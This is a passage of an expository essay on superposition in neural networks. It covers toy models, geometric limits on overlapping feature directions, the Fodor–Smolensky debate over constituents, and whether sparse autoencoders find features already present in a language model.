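Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) give a similar example with "cat" and "happy" in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the feature adds to the layer's activation, from its probe vector, which holds the weights used to read the feature. For a feature to be read accurately, its probe vector must be nearly at right angles to the other features' representation vectors. Garg and colleagues prove that the readings can stay accurate even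 when all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction.

Reading features from overlapping directions amplifies noise. The readout vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it amplifies noise in the layer by a quarter compared with a vector of length 1. If the two feature directions were just under six degrees apart, the readout vector would need a length of about ten.

Reading every feature exactly with linear readers becomes impossible only when features outnumber dimensions. Let "past tense" have the direction (0, 1) in the same layer. Its reader must return 0 for "French", so its first weight must be 0. It must also return 0 for "bridge", so its second weight must be 0. This reader returns 0 for everything, including "past tense". The same happens in larger layers, because once there are more directions than dimensions, at least one direction is a weighted sum of the others.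 A reader that returns 0 for all the others must then return 0 for that one.

### Five features in a plane

After taking a dot product, each unit in a network adds its bias and then usually applies a simple non-linear function. One common function, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Together with a negative bias, it acts as a threshold.

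Suppose that a layer with two units represents five features, A to E, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction has length 1, so the dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. This is 0.309 for neighbours, which are 72 degrees apart, and −0.809 for directions 144 degrees apart. If only A is active, at strength 1, five readers that use the feature directions as their weights give these results:

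| Feature | Reading | After a bias of −0.309 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| B | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |
| D | −0.809 | −1.118 | 0 |
| E | 0.309 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold removes all four false readings. It also lowers the reading for A, but later weights can restore it by multiplying by about 1.45. The method is therefore exact when only one feature is active at a time and its strength is always 1. It works less well for graded features, because a feature at strength 0.3 would fall below the threshold and disappear. It can also fail when two features are active, because they can add up to a vector that looks like a third feature.

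### Thousands of dimensions

Spaces with many dimensions have far more room for directions that are almost at right angles. If we pick two directions at random in a space of *d* dimensions, their overlap has a typical size of 1/√*d*. With 4,096 dimensions, the width of some language models, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. A standard bound that Garg and colleagues use gives at least 28,000 directions in such a space whose overlaps all stay below 0.1, and more than 100 quadrillion if we allow overlaps up to 0.2.

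Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose 50 features are active at strength 1, and we read a feature that is absent. Each active feature adds its overlap with the absent one to the reading. If all 50 overlaps had the same sign, the total would be 50/64, or about 0.78. With random directions, about half are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel, and the typical total is √50/64, or about 0.11.

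With a threshold of 0.5, an absent feature would look present only if the noise reached four and a half times its typical size, which happens about three times in a million. A layer with 100,000 features would then produce about one such error every three inputs. If 400 features were active instead of 50, the typical noise would be 0.31, and each input would produce more than 5,000 errors.

Sparsity, the condition that few features are active at once, makes the noise tolerable because the interference on any input comes only from the features active on that input, however many others the layer could represent. Representing more features creates more chances for an error, but the noise on each reading stays the same.

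A better arrangement than a random one could reduce the overlaps only slightly. A result from 1974, the Welch bound, says that among *n* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1))).

For three directions in a plane, the bound is 0.5, and three directions 120 degrees apart meet it. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 0.61, while the largest overlap in the pentagon is 0.81. For 100,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, the bound is 0.0153.

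The same formula also sets a minimum for the root-mean-square overlap across all pairs, and random directions come very close to it. Training therefore cannot reduce overall overlap much below chance, but it can affect which features overlap, for example by giving larger overlaps to features that rarely occur together.

### The toy models of 2022

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used very small networks to test whether training produces superposition, which the geometry alone doesn't show. Each input was a list of values for invented features, each value being zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network used a table of weights to compress the list into fewer numbers, then used the same weights in reverse, with biases and a ReLU, to rebuild it. Training reduced the squared errors in the rebuilt list, with errors counting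 for more on features the researchers had made more important. Because the researchers had defined the features, they could look up each one's direction in the trained weights.

One set of networks had 20 features and five dimensions. When all the features were active all the time, the networks represented the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks represented more of them along overlapping directions. The less important features began to share dimensions first, mostly in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A comparison network without the ReLU never represented more than five features, however sparse they were.

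The simplest case is a network with two features and one dimension. The network can use the dimension for one feature and ignore the other, or it can represent one feature as a positive number and the other as a negative number. With a ReLU reader for each sign, the second arrangement fails only when both features are active and cancel out. Shi and colleagues calculate the errors for features that are either on or off, each on with probability *p*. Ignoring a feature gives an average squared error of *p*, while using opposite signs gives 2*p*². If each feature is active on one input in twenty, sharing the dimension reduces the error tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005. If each is active half the time, sharing has no advantage. A linear reader, by contrast, can account for at most half the variation in each feature, however rare the features are.

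Elhage and colleagues trained many networks on this two-feature problem, varying how sparse the features were and how important the second one was. Each network ignored the second feature, superposed it with the first or gave it the dimension to itself, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. They also compared the possible arrangements mathematically and found that the best one changes abruptly. But in a comment published with the article, Tom McGrath solved a version without biases exactly and found that the best weights change smoothly across part of one boundary. He also found that when both features are common and important, the best solution can give them nearly the same direction, so the network fails to distinguish them.

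In a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small groups, each arranged as a regular geometric figure. Elhage and colleagues found these groups by calculating what fraction of a dimension each feature had. For directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared overlaps with all features, including itself. In a pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655 = 2.5, so each feature has two fifths of a dimension. The fractions clustered at one half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles, three quarters for tetrahedra and two fifths for pentagons.

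In another experiment, the directions of five features formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When the researchers made one feature more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, until the pentagon suddenly collapsed into two pairs of opposite directions and the network stopped representing the rare feature.

These sharp changes concern which features a network learns to represent and where it puts them. They are not evidence that superposed features are discrete tokens, because after training, the reading for a feature on a particular input can still take any value in a continuous range. Elhage and colleagues described the geometry as in some ways "too elegant to be true" and thought some of it was probably specific to their toy model. They were more confident that real networks use superposition in some form.

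### Do language models use superposition?

It is hard to check a language model for superposition directly, because nobody has a list of its features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) avoided this problem by treating each item in the model's vocabulary as a feature. These items are words and parts of words, which engineers call "tokens" (not in the philosophical sense). Liu and colleagues studied the model's last table of weights, which holds one direction for each item.

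"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling" (2025) examined four families of openly available language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between the directions representing different tokens fell roughly in proportion to 1 divided by the number of dimensions. The paper's toy model, a variant of the one in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), predicts that under strong superposition the part of a model's prediction error that depends on width should fall at the same rate. In the real models, the fitted exponent for width was −0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted −1. The paper concludes that language models are strongly superposed.

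This is good evidence about the last step of a language model, but part of the result was unavoidable. More than 50,000 vocabulary items cannot all have directions at right angles to one another in a few thousand dimensions, and random directions would show the same decline in overlap. Shi and colleagues add that the matching rates do not show what causes the error to fall throughout the network. The result also provides little evidence about the middle layers, where researchers look for features such as "French" or "past tense".

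*Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses the sparsity of features to estimate how many a layer could hold. For Pythia-410M, a small open model, the estimate is about 27 features per dimension if each feature is active on 0.8 per cent of inputs. This is a theoretical ceiling, so it doesn't show how many features the model represents.

Many real features also occur together, unlike those in most of the 2022 experiments. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of toy network on passages from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and each word was a feature. The researchers still knew all the features, but the features now occurred in realistic combinations.

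In this setting, interference often helped. The direction for "December" was partly aligned with the direction for "Christmas", so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas" in passages that contained both. When "December" appeared alone, the bias and ReLU could remove the false reading. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, with each month near those it most often appeared with. No two were at right angles, yet linear readers recovered 98 per cent of the variation in the month features. The earlier proof that exact linear reading is impossible still holds, because it covers every combination of features, while Prieto and colleagues measured accuracy on the combinations that occur in text.

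The words associated with the Beatles are harder to reconcile with separability. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly registered it. In real passages, which usually contained related words such as the band members' surnames, the network recovered more than half of the variation in "Beatles". The surrounding words improved the reading in 81 per cent of the passages that contained "Beatles". A separable token should be readable whatever else is present, but this one was readable only alongside certain other words. One could reasonably say that the trained network partly infers "Beatles" from context instead of reading a separate token for it.

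Which features occur together also affects how much the arrangement of directions varies between training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares networks trained from different random starting weights. The arrangements differed greatly between networks when features occurred independently, but were nearly identical when all the features were strongly correlated.

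### Computing with superposed features

The toy networks described so far only store features and rebuild them. A language model must also compute new features from old ones, such as whether a text is both in French and about a bridge. If it had to separate all its features onto different units before each step, superposition would be useful only for storage.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute absolute values, such as turning −0.4 into 0.4. The obvious method uses two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. Their network had 40 hidden units and 100 features, so this method could handle only 20 of them. When the features were sparse, training produced solutions that handled more features by sharing units. In some of these, one unit carried two features with very unequal weights, so the first feature interfered strongly with the second,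 but the second interfered little with the first. Another unit cancelled the strong interference by pushing the false output below zero, and the final ReLU set it to zero.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, designed a network that detects every pair of features. Each unit receives input from a random selection of features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its features are present. The average of all the units that receive input from both "French" and "bridge" shows whether both features are present. Other pairs also activate some of these units, but if few features are present, they don't activate many, and the average stays close to the right answer.

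A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so a design with one unit per pair would need 500 billion units. In the shared design, the number of units grows only roughly as the square root of the number of features, even with superposed inputs. But this result describes growth for very large numbers, and we can infer little from it about networks of practical size. Shi and colleagues point out that in the bound for the simpler version, whose inputs are not superposed, one factor is about 25 billion when there are a million features.

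Computing features still takes more resources than storing them. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that a network with a fixed number of layers can compute at most about as many new features as the square of its width, if it must be able to compute any chosen list of pairs.

Training can find efficient designs, but it may need a suitable loss function. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. In the original experiment, the network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A follow-up study found that the advantage came from an unintended mixing of the features in the task and vanished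 when the researchers removed the mixing. In a third study, a network trained on squared error handled only half the features. When the researchers penalised large errors more heavily, the network learned a shared code in which each feature used five to seven units and each unit served ten to twelve features.

Hänni and colleagues also show that a wide enough layer with random weights contains readable information about every pair of features. An outside observer can therefore find a direction for "French text about a bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about such texts. On Dennett's definition, the feature is explicit only if some later part of the network responds to that direction.

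### Reliable reading without a guarantee

Separability has to hold for every combination of tokens, but when features outnumber dimensions, some combinations may be impossible for any readout to separate. Shi and colleagues give the example of three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane. A ReLU recovers any one of them exactly if it is present alone, but if all three are equally strong, they cancel out and leave the layer in the same state as when none is present.

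If only a few features can be active at once, it may still be possible to read them exactly, but this takes more computation. Results from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that one can find the active features and their exact strengths by searching for the combination with the smallest total strength that would produce the observed vector. The number of dimensions this requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A single layer of readers takes one dot product per feature and does not perform this search.

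Garg and colleagues calculated the width that linear readers need for every reading to be approximately right on every allowed combination. It grows almost as the square of the number of active features, and adding a bias and a ReLU to each reader does not help much. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculated a width that is enough for a typical combination when the feature directions are random. This width grows only in proportion to the number of active features. In 4,096 dimensions with 100,000 features, Vompa's formula allows about 30 active features if all the readings are to stay within 0.5 of their true values with 99 per cent probability.

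In the earlier example, fifty randomly chosen active features add noise of about 0.11 to the reading of an absent feature. But if we activate only the ten features that lean furthest towards the absent one, out of the 100,000 with random directions, they add about 0.6. That can cause a mistake that fifty random features almost never cause.

Such combinations can matter in practice. Elhage and colleagues searched for small input changes that would most damage a toy network's output, and found that its vulnerability to them more than tripled as superposition formed. Related features also tend to occur together in ordinary text, so their combinations aren't random, and their directions may partly align. The Beatles example shows that this overlap can improve a reading, but it can also produce a false reading when the related words occur without the expected word.

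Superposed features fail separability as a strict requirement because the other features present can cause one to be misread. No physical token is perfectly readable, but a printed "e" becomes illegible because of something like smeared ink, not because of the letters around it. A network can still read superposed features reliably if few are active, if those are strong enough to stand out from the noise, and if the directions of the others don't happen to overlap much with that of the one it is reading.

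## Is a feature really present when it is one term in a sum?

A network may be able to read "French" from a layer even if the layer contains no separate item for "French". The number 12 is 7 plus 5, and subtracting 5 gives 7, but we wouldn't conclude that 12 contains a 7. An activation vector, such as 6, 2, 4, 0 in the invented four-unit layer, can also be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. If the terms exist only because someone chose to write the sum that way, they are part of the description, not the network. Superposed features would then fail the requirement that tokens not depend on the describer's choices.

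### Fodor and McLaughlin against Smolensky

People who can think that Andy loves Betty can also think that Betty loves Andy. Fodor and Pylyshyn used facts like this to argue against connectionism in 1988. The classical theory explains them by holding that both thoughts contain the same mental symbols in a different arrangement. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), Smolensky answered with a scheme that encodes a sentence as a sum of vectors, one for each word in its grammatical role. Every unit can help represent every word, but one can still extract each word exactly if the sentence stays within the network's capacity.

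Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that the words are not really in the sum. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes their definition, on which one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". Written words satisfy this, since nobody can write "Andy loves Betty" without writing "Andy". But a network can be in the state that equals the sum without ever being in the state for "Andy" alone. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the terms of the sum are not tokened, so they cannot cause anything.

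Smolensky replied that the terms have "absolutely indispensable roles in the description and explanation of cognitive behavior". Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation on honeybee navigation that defends Fodor and McLaughlin, tests this reply on a network that exchanges two items. A version with two units is enough to show how it works. Let the direction (0.8, 0.6) stand for the first position and (−0.6, 0.8) for the second. With the value 5 in the first position and 1 in the second, the state is (3.4, 3.8). The next two units have these weights:

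| | Weight from unit 1 | Weight from unit 2 | Input received |
|---|---|---|---|
| first output unit | −0.96 | 0.28 | −2.2 |
| second output unit | 0.28 | 0.96 | 4.6 |

The result, (−2.2, 4.6), is the state with 1 in the first position and 5 in the second. We can't explain why these weights work without mentioning the two values. We work out which weights would extract each value and which would write it into the other position, then combine them all into one table of four weights. But the network has only the combined table. It swaps the values in one step, and no unit ever holds a 5 or a 1.

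Tetzlaff concludes that the explanation relies on mathematical relations between vectors, not on events in which either item causes something. This seems right for the exchange network. Smolensky himself described such operations as "mathematical relations between patterns of activity", not as processes that the network carries out over time.

The case is different when the network goes on to use one of the values. If another unit has the weights 0.8 and 0.6, it receives 2.72 + 2.28 = 5 from the state (3.4, 3.8), because the state extends that far along the first direction. It would receive 5 whatever the second value was. Tetzlaff repeats Fodor and McLaughlin's principle that "counterfactual causes cannot have actual effects". The principle is true, but the cause here is a property of the state that did occur, not a state that would have occurred if the first value had been alone. Similarly,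 a table has some extent in every horizontal direction, and none of these extents is a separate object, but its width still determines whether it fits through a door.

So a term in a sum can make a causal difference without being tokened in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense. Aydede thinks that sense is too narrow. On Aydede's reading, Fodor and McLaughlin stipulate that constituents must be tokened but never show that a process could not respond to structure in some other way. Aydede takes the language of thought to require structured representations and processes sensitive to that structure, and treats how a system physically realises the structure as a matter of implementation. Tetzlaff argues that if the terms were tokened, Smolensky's network would just be a classical symbol system in an unusual medium.

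That would have undermined Smolensky's attempt to offer an alternative to the classical theory, but it would help anyone looking for discrete tokens. Fodor returned to the dispute in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), as did McLaughlin in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997). According to the blog post *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, Smolensky later said that the dispute ended with neither side persuaded.

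### Notes in a chord

Smolensky also suggested that the terms might be like the notes of a chord. The notes' sound waves combine into one pressure wave at the eardrum, but a listener can hear each note.

Tetzlaff accepts that the waves are all present but denies that the terms of a vector are like them. Two waves can cross without changing each other, and the displacement at each point is the sum of what each would produce alone. According to Tetzlaff, a combined wave results from physical interactions among waves that really occur, while a network can compute a sum whose terms have never occurred. A tape recording of the chord, unlike the combined wave, holds only the pattern for the whole chord. Tetzlaff allows that equipment can recover the notes from the tape, but points out that one could also give every kind of chord its own number, which would carry information about the notes without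 having them as parts.

The contrast between waves and vectors is less sharp than this. A single loudspeaker can produce the chord with one complicated movement. The separate waves then never exist, but a listener hears the same notes. The law that Tetzlaff cites for waves also holds in networks, up to the point where a unit applies its non-linear function. A unit's input from the sum of two vectors is the sum of the inputs it would receive from each. The numbering scheme lacks this property, since adding a note to a chord would not add a fixed amount to the chord's number.

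However, the fact that waves add does not determine which waves a sound contains. Two violins playing the same A, at 440 cycles per second, produce two waves if we count by source but only one component at that frequency. A single violin playing that A also produces components at 880, 1,320 and higher multiples, so one source produces many frequencies. Frequencies have a special standing because some things respond to them selectively. A tuning fork made for 440 cycles per second begins to vibrate when the sound has a component at that frequency, and different places along the inner ear respond to different frequencies.

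*Vector Mereology* (Pickering, Baron and Tanner, 2026) gives an example closer to a network layer. Some seismic waves shake the ground sideways as they travel. When such a wave enters rock with parallel cracks, it can split into a faster wave that shakes the ground along the cracks and a slower one that shakes it across them. Infinitely many pairs of movements add up to the original one, and the direction of the cracks determines which pair separates.

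Pickering and colleagues ask when one vector is a physical part of another, mainly for quantum mechanics. One simple definition counts a vector as a part whenever something can be added to it to get the whole. Every vector is then part of every other, because the difference between them can always be added. If the added vector must also be at right angles to the part, then a part of a part need not be a part. For example, (0, 1) is part of (1, 1), and (1, 1) is part of (2, 0), but (0, 1) is not part of (2, 0). Allowing only one fixed set of directions would avoid this, but they regard such a choice as a matter of convenience. They settle on a definition under which any shorter vector in the same space is a part, even if other parts cancel it.

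This sense of "part" doesn't help us count tokens, though it may suit quantum mechanics. The vector 6, 2, 4, 0 has a length of about 7.5, so a "question" term of strength 1 would be part of it, even though the reading for "question" is zero. The layer would contain a "question" part during almost every statement. So a term must be more than a part in this sense to count as present. The cracked rock example suggests that something must also respond to one decomposition in particular.

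### One state, two descriptions

With superposed features, the choice between decompositions can arise even after one has fixed the list of feature directions. In the pentagon example, if A and C are both active at strength 1, their sum is 0.618 times the direction for B:

**v**₁ + **v**₃ = 0.618 **v**₂

where **v**₁, **v**₂ and **v**₃ are the directions for A, B and C. The number is twice the cosine of 72 degrees, the angle between neighbours. The state with A and C at full strength is therefore the same physical state as the one with B alone at strength 0.618. The five readers from the earlier example respond to it as follows:

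| Feature | Reading | After a bias of −0.309 and the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.191 | 0 |
| B | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| C | 0.191 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0 |
| E | −0.5 | 0 |

After the later weights scale the result back up, B is about 0.45 and the other four features are zero. An input with A and C but not B has therefore been read as B alone.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input and for something inside the network. It recommends the philosophers' distinction between a representation's content, which is what it stands for, and its vehicle, which is the internal item that carries the content. In the pentagon example, we know that the input had A and C because we chose it, but we can't tell from this whether the layer has two vehicles or one.

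Compressed sensing, which looks for the smallest total strength, would also choose the description with B, since 0.618 is less than 2. It would therefore be wrong about the input, as would a method that chooses the shortest description.

### When a sparse description is unique

A dictionary is a list of directions used to build vectors. For some dictionaries, a vector with few active features can have only one description. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) states the condition using the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that can sum to zero when each has a nonzero weight. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, every vector has at most one description with *m* or fewer active features.

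Suppose two different descriptions, each with at most *m* active features, give the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum of at most 2*m* directions that equals zero, so those directions are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2*m*, no set of that size is linearly dependent, so two such descriptions can't exist.

In the pentagon, no two directions lie on the same line, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is 3. Because this is greater than 2, a description with one active feature is unique among such descriptions. The guarantee fails for two active features because it would require a spark greater than 4.

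In theory, large layers allow unique descriptions with many more active features. If the feature directions are random in 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 of them are almost certain to be linearly independent, which gives a spark of 4,097. A description with up to 2,048 active features is then unique, however many directions the dictionary contains. With 100,000 random directions, the formula in the previous section allowed only about 30 active features for accurate linear readings. A state can therefore have a unique sparse description that linear readings can't accurately recover.

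This guarantee holds only if the numbers are exact. Two descriptions with 2,048 active features each can together involve 4,096 different directions. In a typical set of that many random directions, some weighted sum has a length of only a few ten-thousandths, even though the squares of its weights add up to 1. Two very different descriptions can then give almost the same vector, and a little noise would hide the difference.

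The spark also depends on the worst group of directions in the dictionary, which is the smallest linearly dependent one. Suppose a dictionary has directions for "French", "city" and "French city", and the third is exactly the sum of the first two. These three are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the guarantee covers only one active feature, even if all the other directions are well spread out. The same vector for a text about Lyon could then come from "French city" alone or from "French" and "city" together.

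Calculating the spark is impractical for large dictionaries, so researchers often use the largest overlap between any two directions instead. A standard result guarantees uniqueness if this overlap, multiplied by 2*m* − 1, is less than 1. (Wang and colleagues print *m* − 1, but the pentagon would then wrongly pass with two active features.) For 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.1, which guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features. The true limit may be much higher, because uniqueness can hold even when this test fails.

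### The network or its usual inputs?

The spark depends only on the directions, so if the directions are a fact about the network, the spark is too. Whether one dictionary is the right one for a network is a separate problem. Even with the right dictionary, a description is unique only if few features are active, which depends on the input. The same trained network can have a unique description for every ordinary input and several for an unusual one.

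The strengths of the features matter as well as their number. Suppose that features in the pentagon are always either off or at strength 1, and that at most two are active. The sixteen possible combinations then give sixteen different states. B at strength 0.618 never occurs, so the ambiguous state can only come from A and C. If we leave the layer unchanged but move the network to a setting where B is often weak and A never occurs with C, the same state can only come from B.

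This dependence on surroundings does not prove that the tokens are absent from the layer. Printed letters can depend on their surroundings in a similar way, and we do not infer that there are no letters on the page. In some typefaces, "rn" looks exactly like "m", so the same mark could be two letters in "modern" or one in "modem". How the printer made the mark, or which word makes sense in the sentence, settles which it is.

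A person reading "modern" can use the rest of the sentence as context, but the next layer of a simple network receives only the current state. If A and C together produce the same state as a weak B, anything that depends only on that state will respond the same way in both cases. The history of the inputs can give us a reason to say that the state stands for A and C, but that history has no further effect on the network's processing.

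In *Position*, a paper on causal claims about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that an identifiability result, which shows that the evidence determines a quantity, concerns what one can recover and not what entities exist. A proof that a sparse description is unique is an identifiability result. It shows that someone who knows the dictionary and is entitled to assume sparsity can recover one list of active features, but not that the network divides its state in the same way.

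### Changing the coordinates

Descriptions of superposition usually say that feature directions are nearly at right angles. This may also depend on how one describes the network, because the angles can change while the computation stays the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, without changing any later result.

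In a layer with two units, let the directions for two features be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The new coordinates leave the first direction alone and turn the second into (1, 1):

| | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| direction of feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| direction of feature 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| cosine of the angle between them | 0 | 0.707 |
| weights that read feature 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
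| weights that read feature 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| state with 3 of feature 1 and 2 of feature 2 | (3, 2) | (5, 2) |
| readings | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

The angle between the features has changed from 90 to 45 degrees, and both readings are still exactly right. A researcher who took the dot product of the new state with the direction of feature 1 would get 5 and might report interference of 2. The network doesn't have this interference because it reads the feature with different weights.

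Other facts about the layer don't depend on the coordinates. If we stretch the pentagon into a lopsided shape, A plus C is still 0.618 times B, so the spark and the ambiguity are unchanged. The number of features, the number of dimensions and the amount each feature contributes to each later unit also stay the same. The overlap between feature directions does change. To treat near-right angles as a fact about the network, we need a reason, based on the network itself, to prefer one way of measuring angles.

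One candidate is the non-linear function that each unit applies to its own input. In the original coordinates, a ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). In the new coordinates, the same state is (1, −2), which the ReLU turns into (1, 0), and converting this back to the original coordinates gives (1, 0) instead of (3, 0). Changing coordinates now changes the result. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis. A basis is a minimal set of directions from which one can build every vector in exactly one way. The units' directions are special because the function acts on each unit separately, but features don't necessarily line up with them.

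A ReLU makes the individual units a preferred set of axes, but the angles between directions still depend on how each unit is scaled. We can double a unit's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing anything else in the network, because the ReLU of twice a number is twice the ReLU of that number. But if we do this to the first of two units, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Many smooth functions used in place of the ReLU do not scale in this way, so they leave less freedom to rescale the units. And researchers often look for features at points in a language model where no function acts on single units.

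At those points, normalisation is a better candidate. In many language models, each block of computation adds its output to a running total, which is a vector, and the next block rescales that vector to a standard size before using it. The rescaling depends on the sum of the squares of the vector's entries. (Some versions first subtract the average entry from every entry.) Apart from uniform scaling, only rotations and reflections of the coordinates leave this calculation unchanged, and these preserve angles. So normalisation gives the network a measure of angle that nobody had to choose.

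The angle has only a limited effect, though. Two features of strength 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 1.85 if they are at 45 degrees. If the block rescales both vectors to length 1, an exact reading of either feature is 0.71 in the first case and 0.54 in the second, so features at a smaller angle weaken each other slightly more. But rescaling multiplies all the readings by the same factor, so it cannot cause one feature to be read as another. Although normalisation gives a reason to measure angles in the ordinary way, it gives no reason to think that right angles make features separate.

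Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a different measure in 2023, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. An inner product is a rule, like the dot product, that determines lengths and angles. Their causal inner product puts two concepts at right angles if each can vary without the other, as a word's language and its grammatical gender might. They estimated it from the spread of a model's output directions for words and tested it on Llama 2. The rule changes with the coordinates, so the angles stay the same whichever coordinates are used.

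In 2024, Park and colleagues extended the approach to hierarchies of concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal". Later that year, Satvik Golechha and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that the same geometry appears in high-dimensional spaces even where it should not.

By definition, the causal inner product also puts freely varying concepts at right angles, so finding them at right angles is poor evidence that they are separate items. If the directions of a layer's features are linearly independent, some inner product will put them all at right angles. No inner product can do this when there are more features than dimensions. This limit is a fact about the layer and doesn't depend on which inner product is chosen, but it counts against the independence of superposed features.

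### What later units respond to

The weights of later units can select terms without using angles, but this takes more than one unit. The unit that reads "French", with weights (1, −0.75), receives 1 from both the "French" direction (1, 0) and (1.6, 0.8), so its response doesn't determine which of these vectors is the "French" term. The unit that reads "bridge", with weights (0, 1.25), receives 0 from (1, 0) and 1 from (1.6, 0.8). Only (1, 0) adds 1 to the "French" reading and 0 to the "bridge" reading. Together, the two units pick out one way of dividing the state, as the cracks in the rock do, and the division is the same in any coordinates.

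When a layer has more independent readings than dimensions, there may be no vector that changes the "French" reading without changing any others, because the other readings may already involve every dimension of the layer. Thresholds can solve much of this problem by removing small changes. But then a range of slightly different vectors may work equally well as the "French" term, and whether the thresholds remove the unwanted changes depends on what else is active. We also can't simply read the terms off the weights of a language model's units, because most units respond to several unrelated features.

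A unique description cannot replace such a role. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. The difference exists before anyone tests for it. Similarly, an observer could find the readable directions in Hänni and colleagues' layer of random weights, but explicit representation requires something in the system itself to detect them, as the magnet detects the difference between the filings.

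Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that a network has one true decomposition, since scientists describe living things as organisms, organs or cells without having to choose. Those descriptions nest, because cells make up organs, which make up organisms, but the descriptions "A and C" and "a weak B" do not. If both were correct, the layer would hold three tokens, more than either description includes.

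Later units can determine which features a state contains even when its sparse description is not unique. The five simple readers treat the ambiguous state as B, so in a network with only those readers, the state contains one token, which misrepresents the input. Because B is never this weak, a different network could use several further layers to respond as if A and C were present. In that network, the same two numbers would contain tokens of A and C. This would take more than one threshold. B and E together produce the same state as A at strength 0.618, which lies on a straight line between the empty state and A alone, so a unit with a single threshold cannot detect B there without also detecting it in at least one of the other two states.

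## Does a sparse autoencoder find features that were already there?

Feature directions are hard to find from the weights of later units, so researchers usually collect many activation vectors and look for a dictionary, which is a set of directions that can rebuild each vector using only a few of them. The common tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train after the language model is finished, without changing the model's weights. Training an SAE yields a dictionary for almost any collection of vectors, so the dictionary does not prove that the network already contained those features.

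### One vector through an autoencoder

Researchers first run the language model on a large body of text. For every word or part of a word, they record the activation vector at one point in the model. The SAE's encoder then computes a value for each latent, a unit in the SAE's hidden layer:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**e**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ)

Here **x** is the recorded vector, **e**ᵢ is the list of encoder weights for latent *i*, and *b*ᵢ is its bias. The decoder has a direction **d**ᵢ for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds up the results, usually with a constant vector that the example below leaves out:

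**x**′ = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

The decoder's directions make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights of both parts to reduce the average of

‖**x** − **x**′‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

over all the recorded vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. It would be more direct to penalise the number of active latents, but, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, this number hardly ever changes when the weights change slightly, so it gives training nothing to follow. Researchers also have to fix the length of the directions or include it in the penalty. Otherwise training could halve every latent's value and double the length of its direction, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

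Suppose that an SAE for a layer with two units has three latents, that each latent's encoder weights equal its decoder direction, and that every bias is −0.1. The recorded vector is (−1.7, 2.6):

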